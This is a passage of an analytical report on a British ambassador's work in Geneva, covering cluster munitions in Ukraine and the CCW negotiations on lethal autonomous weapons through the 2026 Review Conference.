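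Ukraine was the difficult subject. In *Meeting Flags Cluster Munitions Harm in Ukraine*, Abramson (2022) cites a monitoring project's count of at least 689 casualties from cluster munition attacks there in the first half of 2022. The project had counted 149 casualties worldwide in the whole of 2021, all from leftover munitions. Russia was responsible for the vast majority of cluster munition use in Ukraine, but the Cluster Munition Coalition said in its *CMC Statement on Universalization* (2022) that Ukraine also appeared to have used them at least three times.

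In his opening address, Liddle blamed Russia by name for the invasion. The final report, which was more cautious, condemned "any use of cluster munitions by any actor" and expressed grave concern about their use in Ukraine, but did not say in those passages who had used them. Members had argued for years over whether to name specific cases, and the text was contentious again. Cuba spoke seven times in the discussion of the first draft, though the list of speakers does not give its reasons. The wording covered Ukraine's apparent use as well as Russia's, but put no particular pressure on Russia, which was responsible for most of the casualties.

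### A majority vote and an existing treaty

The General Assembly gave Britain a way around the consensus rule. Within 16 months of the launch, the Assembly had created a working group, although Russia and China voted against it. But the vote only ensured that talks would take place. The group still had to agree on a report, which Russia could block much as it could have in the CD. A large majority also didn't settle which approach was better, because many governments voted for both. The General Assembly once backed talks based on the Russian and Chinese draft by 132 votes to 34, with 21 abstentions, according to the UN.

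As president of the cluster munitions treaty, Liddle worked with countries that had already accepted legal duties, and their progress was easier to measure. Contaminated countries and territories, including some outside the treaty, cleared a record 151 square kilometres in 2021. But only Afghanistan, among ten contaminated member states, was on course to finish clearance without another extension.

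The treaty's main weakness is that important military powers are outside it, the same weakness Liddle had identified when he defended the CD. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a member. The United States, also outside, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved*, published by NPA, a Norwegian aid organisation that clears mines. The space talks do include the main powers but have not bound them to anything new.

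Nigeria, a Commonwealth country, joined the cluster munitions convention in 2023 and South Sudan joined in 2024, though there is no evidence that British lobbying persuaded either. In 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

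## The talks on lethal autonomous weapons

Throughout Liddle's time in Geneva, Britain wanted to keep the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. By contrast, it took space security to the UN General Assembly, where Russia could not block a resolution. Liddle headed the UK delegation to the LAWS talks, but his signed remarks about them are brief.

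### How the CCW handles autonomous weapons

The CCW has 128 parties, and each chooses which of its protocols to join. Governments can add a protocol to deal with a new weapon, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, before any army regularly used them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this as a precedent.

The parties began discussing LAWS at informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the 2016 Review Conference they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can take part in the GGE, and diplomats lead most delegations, so it is not a panel of independent specialists, despite its name. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups can attend and speak, but only governments can make decisions.

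The GGE cannot adopt rules. It reports to the parties, who decide what it should do next at an annual meeting or at a Review Conference, held about every five years. They need consensus on the report, the next mandate and the number of days the GGE will meet. A state that opposes a treaty therefore has several chances to slow the talks.

### Liddle's role in 2019

The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) names Liddle as head of the UK delegation for that year's sessions in March and August. His alternate was Lieutenant Colonel David Walker, from the Ministry of Defence's arms control centre. Six of the ten British delegates worked in defence, including a legal officer and two scientific advisers. The other four, including an intern, came from the UK's disarmament office in Geneva. The technical and military arguments therefore probably came largely from the Ministry of Defence.

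It is harder to establish who spoke for Britain. *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, a list kept by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, identifies the British speaker in the 2021 general debate only as "Mr." That could have been Liddle, his deputy Simon Cleobury or an official from London.

In a blog post of 2 September about the 2019 talks, Liddle called the subject "hugely complex" and wrote that delegates spent much of their time trying to understand machine learning, its military uses and how existing law might govern them. The parties had agreed on only seven days of meetings, down from ten in 2018, but he did not say who had wanted fewer. The GGE finished at 3.15 in the morning.

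The GGE nevertheless recommended adding an eleventh guiding principle to the ten it had agreed in 2018 and continuing its work for two more years, until the 2021 Review Conference. Liddle considered both steps important and a sign of collective progress.

### The guiding principles

In the principles, governments accept that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also accept that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Armed forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and states must check whether a new weapon would break international law before adopting it.

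Under several principles, developers should guard against hacking, consider whether terrorists could obtain the technology, and assess risks during design and testing. Governments should also consider how the technology might help armed forces comply with the law, and avoid describing it as if it were human. The remaining principles protect peaceful uses of autonomous technology and endorse the CCW as an appropriate forum for the subject.

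The principle added in 2019 concerns human-machine interaction. Governments agreed that people can be involved in different ways and at different stages of a weapon's life, as long as their involvement ensures that the weapon is used lawfully. The involvement needed depends on the circumstances and on what the weapon can do.

This achievement was limited because the principles are not legally binding and the new one did not settle how much control a person must have over an attack, the question that most divided the delegations. Governments that wanted a human to approve every strike could accept the wording, and so could those that thought careful testing beforehand was enough.

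Liddle was just as positive that October in his speech *UN General Assembly 74th Session, First Committee*. He called the CCW "a vital arms control instrument", welcomed the GGE's progress and looked forward to the parties' formal endorsement of the principles, which they gave in November. The speech also covered the arms trade, landmines, cluster munitions and small arms, and only two sentences were about LAWS. He did not say whether Britain wanted a treaty.

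### The British position

The UK delegation mainly argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A weapon that no one could use within those rules is already illegal. The delegation also called a pre-emptive ban premature, because governments had not agreed on what they would be banning and because autonomy might make some attacks more accurate.

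In a working paper of August 2018, just after Liddle arrived, Britain argued that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life. They do so when they set policy, design and test the system, review its legality, train its operators and plan an attack. A person may be unable to intervene in the last seconds of a missile's flight, but earlier decisions still limit where it can go and what it can hit.

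Critics replied that earlier control cannot replace judgement at the time of an attack. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on the situation during the attack, and an engineer setting limits months before cannot know that a school bus will enter the area. The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have effects people cannot adequately predict, and regulate the rest. It agreed with Britain that IHL applies, but thought the existing rules left too much room for interpretation.

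Britain's definition of autonomy also weakened its case. The Ministry of Defence used the word for a machine that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no existing weapon could do. A House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that this definition differed from those of other governments. Under it, Britain's assurance that it had no plans to build fully autonomous weapons ruled out very little.

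In June 2022 the ministry adopted a more useful test, opposing weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It did not specify how much involvement a given context would require.

### The 2021 Review Conference

The GGE ended its last session of 2021 without agreeing on substantive recommendations. The Review Conference in December then gave it a new mandate to consider proposals and develop possible measures.

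In January 2022 Liddle described this as a shift from principles to proposals. He acknowledged that "some delegations and civil society organisations" had wanted to start negotiating a treaty immediately, but argued that the new mandate "challenges all sides of the debate to put their ideas on the table". He did not argue for or against a ban, or explain why Britain had not joined those calling for negotiations.

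Campaigners had wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules and thought the outcome fell far short. They saw another round of discussions as a way for a few military powers to gain time. Liddle's phrase "some delegations" understated the support for a treaty, which dozens of governments already backed. He was right that the GGE's task had changed, but the mandate did not commit anyone to a treaty, and any party could still block the result.

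### Deadlock and the joint papers

Russia objected to the GGE's agenda in March 2022, about two weeks after it invaded Ukraine, so delegates had to begin with informal discussions. In July they again failed to agree on substance. Russia objected to much of the draft report, and the version they finally adopted noted states' proposals but contained few shared conclusions.

Britain had helped write one of those proposals, a March 2022 paper on principles and good practices, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The six governments recommended legal reviews, realistic testing, training for operators and other ways to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The paper would not have created new legal duties.

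In 2023 the same six countries and Poland submitted draft articles to prohibit autonomous weapons that could not be used in compliance with IHL, including those designed to attack civilians. The articles also covered ways to limit the effects of other systems, such as restricting their targets or where and how long they operate.

The articles looked like a treaty, but their prohibitions mostly restated existing law. They were still more specific than the guiding principles, and the GGE took a similar approach in the report it adopted by consensus in May 2023. Governments had put forward proposals and agreed on part of their content, which gives some support to Liddle's hopeful reading of the 2021 mandate. Campaigners could reply that the agreement covered only what was already illegal.

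That December the General Assembly adopted an Austrian-led resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Britain voted for it. In its 2024 submission, which Liddle did not sign, the UK government argued that IHL was an adequate basis for regulating the weapons, that no new treaty was needed and that the CCW was the right forum.

Britain's usual argument for the CCW is that it includes the main military powers and brings legal, military and technical experts together. Liddle had made much the same case for the Conference on Disarmament. But on LAWS, unlike on space, most states wanted something Britain did not support, so the consensus rule protected Britain's position as well as Russia's.

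### The draft text of 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, the parties had given the GGE the more ambitious task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Because the instrument could be either a binding protocol or a political declaration, supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text.

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced his draft, known as the "rolling text", at the second session of 2024, after David Riley had succeeded Liddle. He revised it as the talks went on. In the December 2025 version (CCW GGE, 2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if the operator sets the target's parameters beforehand.

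This definition covers far more than the Ministry of Defence's old one, because it does not require the machine to understand anyone's intentions. For example, a weapon that searches an area for tanks and attacks those it finds could qualify, even though a person set it to look for tanks.

At the GGE's September 2025 session, 42 governments said in a joint statement that the draft was ready for negotiation. Moyes (2025) noted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain was not among them. Moyes, who works for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, contrasted Britain's absence from the statement with its repeated claim that the CCW is its preferred forum. The signatories included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, so Britain could not easily attribute its absence to the demands of the alliance.

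The criticism is fair, but Britain had not changed its policy. In Liddle's time it had also supported work in the CCW without agreeing that the work should lead to a treaty. The statement made that position harder to defend because it brought some of Britain's closest military partners into the group that wanted negotiations.

The group kept growing and had 46 members by November 2025, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. The parties' annual meeting that month lasted only 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted more than 70 supporters by the end of the GGE's March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined.

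### The last session and the final report

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the agreed elements included a description of LAWS, the application of IHL, a requirement for control and human judgement, ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability.

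Much of this matches what Britain had argued since 2018, especially the emphasis on IHL and on the whole life of a weapon. But delegates had to settle difficult details on the last day. According to another automatic transcript published by the United Nations, in den Bosch explained that a system falls within the description because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have identified and a general class of targets from which the system chooses. Giving a system only a general class does not take it outside the description.

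Turkey accepted the report on condition that it created no new legal obligations. It stated that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has, and that the GGE's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. At the preparatory meeting, Austria instead wanted the text to serve as the basis for negotiations, though it complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly regretted what the report left out but considered it a sufficient foundation.

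The UK delegation warmly welcomed the report and called for a new mandate to build on it. It wanted to preserve the consensus and keep the work in the CCW, but did not ask for the treaty negotiations that Austria and the campaigners wanted. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

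The parties reached a deal after four in the morning on 21 November. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes a pledge to hold further talks aimed at developing rules within two years, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. The article names the United States, Russia and Israel among the countries that opposed committing to binding rules, but does not give Britain's position. It quotes a diplomat who thought that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one "remains a possibility".

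Accounts of the deal differ in emphasis. Thöni said the parties had agreed to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks had ended without a treaty mandate because Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both can be true, since the parties could draft a non-binding instrument. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing.

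The later talks partly bear out Liddle's reading of the 2021 mandate. Governments moved from principles to proposals, and by 2026 they had an agreed text that included a working description of the weapons. But this took almost five years, and they did not begin treaty negotiations in that time. The campaigners were therefore right that the 2021 decision offered no reliable route to binding rules. They had less reason to dismiss the discussions themselves, which produced the text they now want states to negotiate from.

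It is uncertain whether another forum would have worked better. A majority of states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for binding rules by the end of 2026, a deadline that states will now miss. After the conference, *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reported warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing much faster than the diplomacy.
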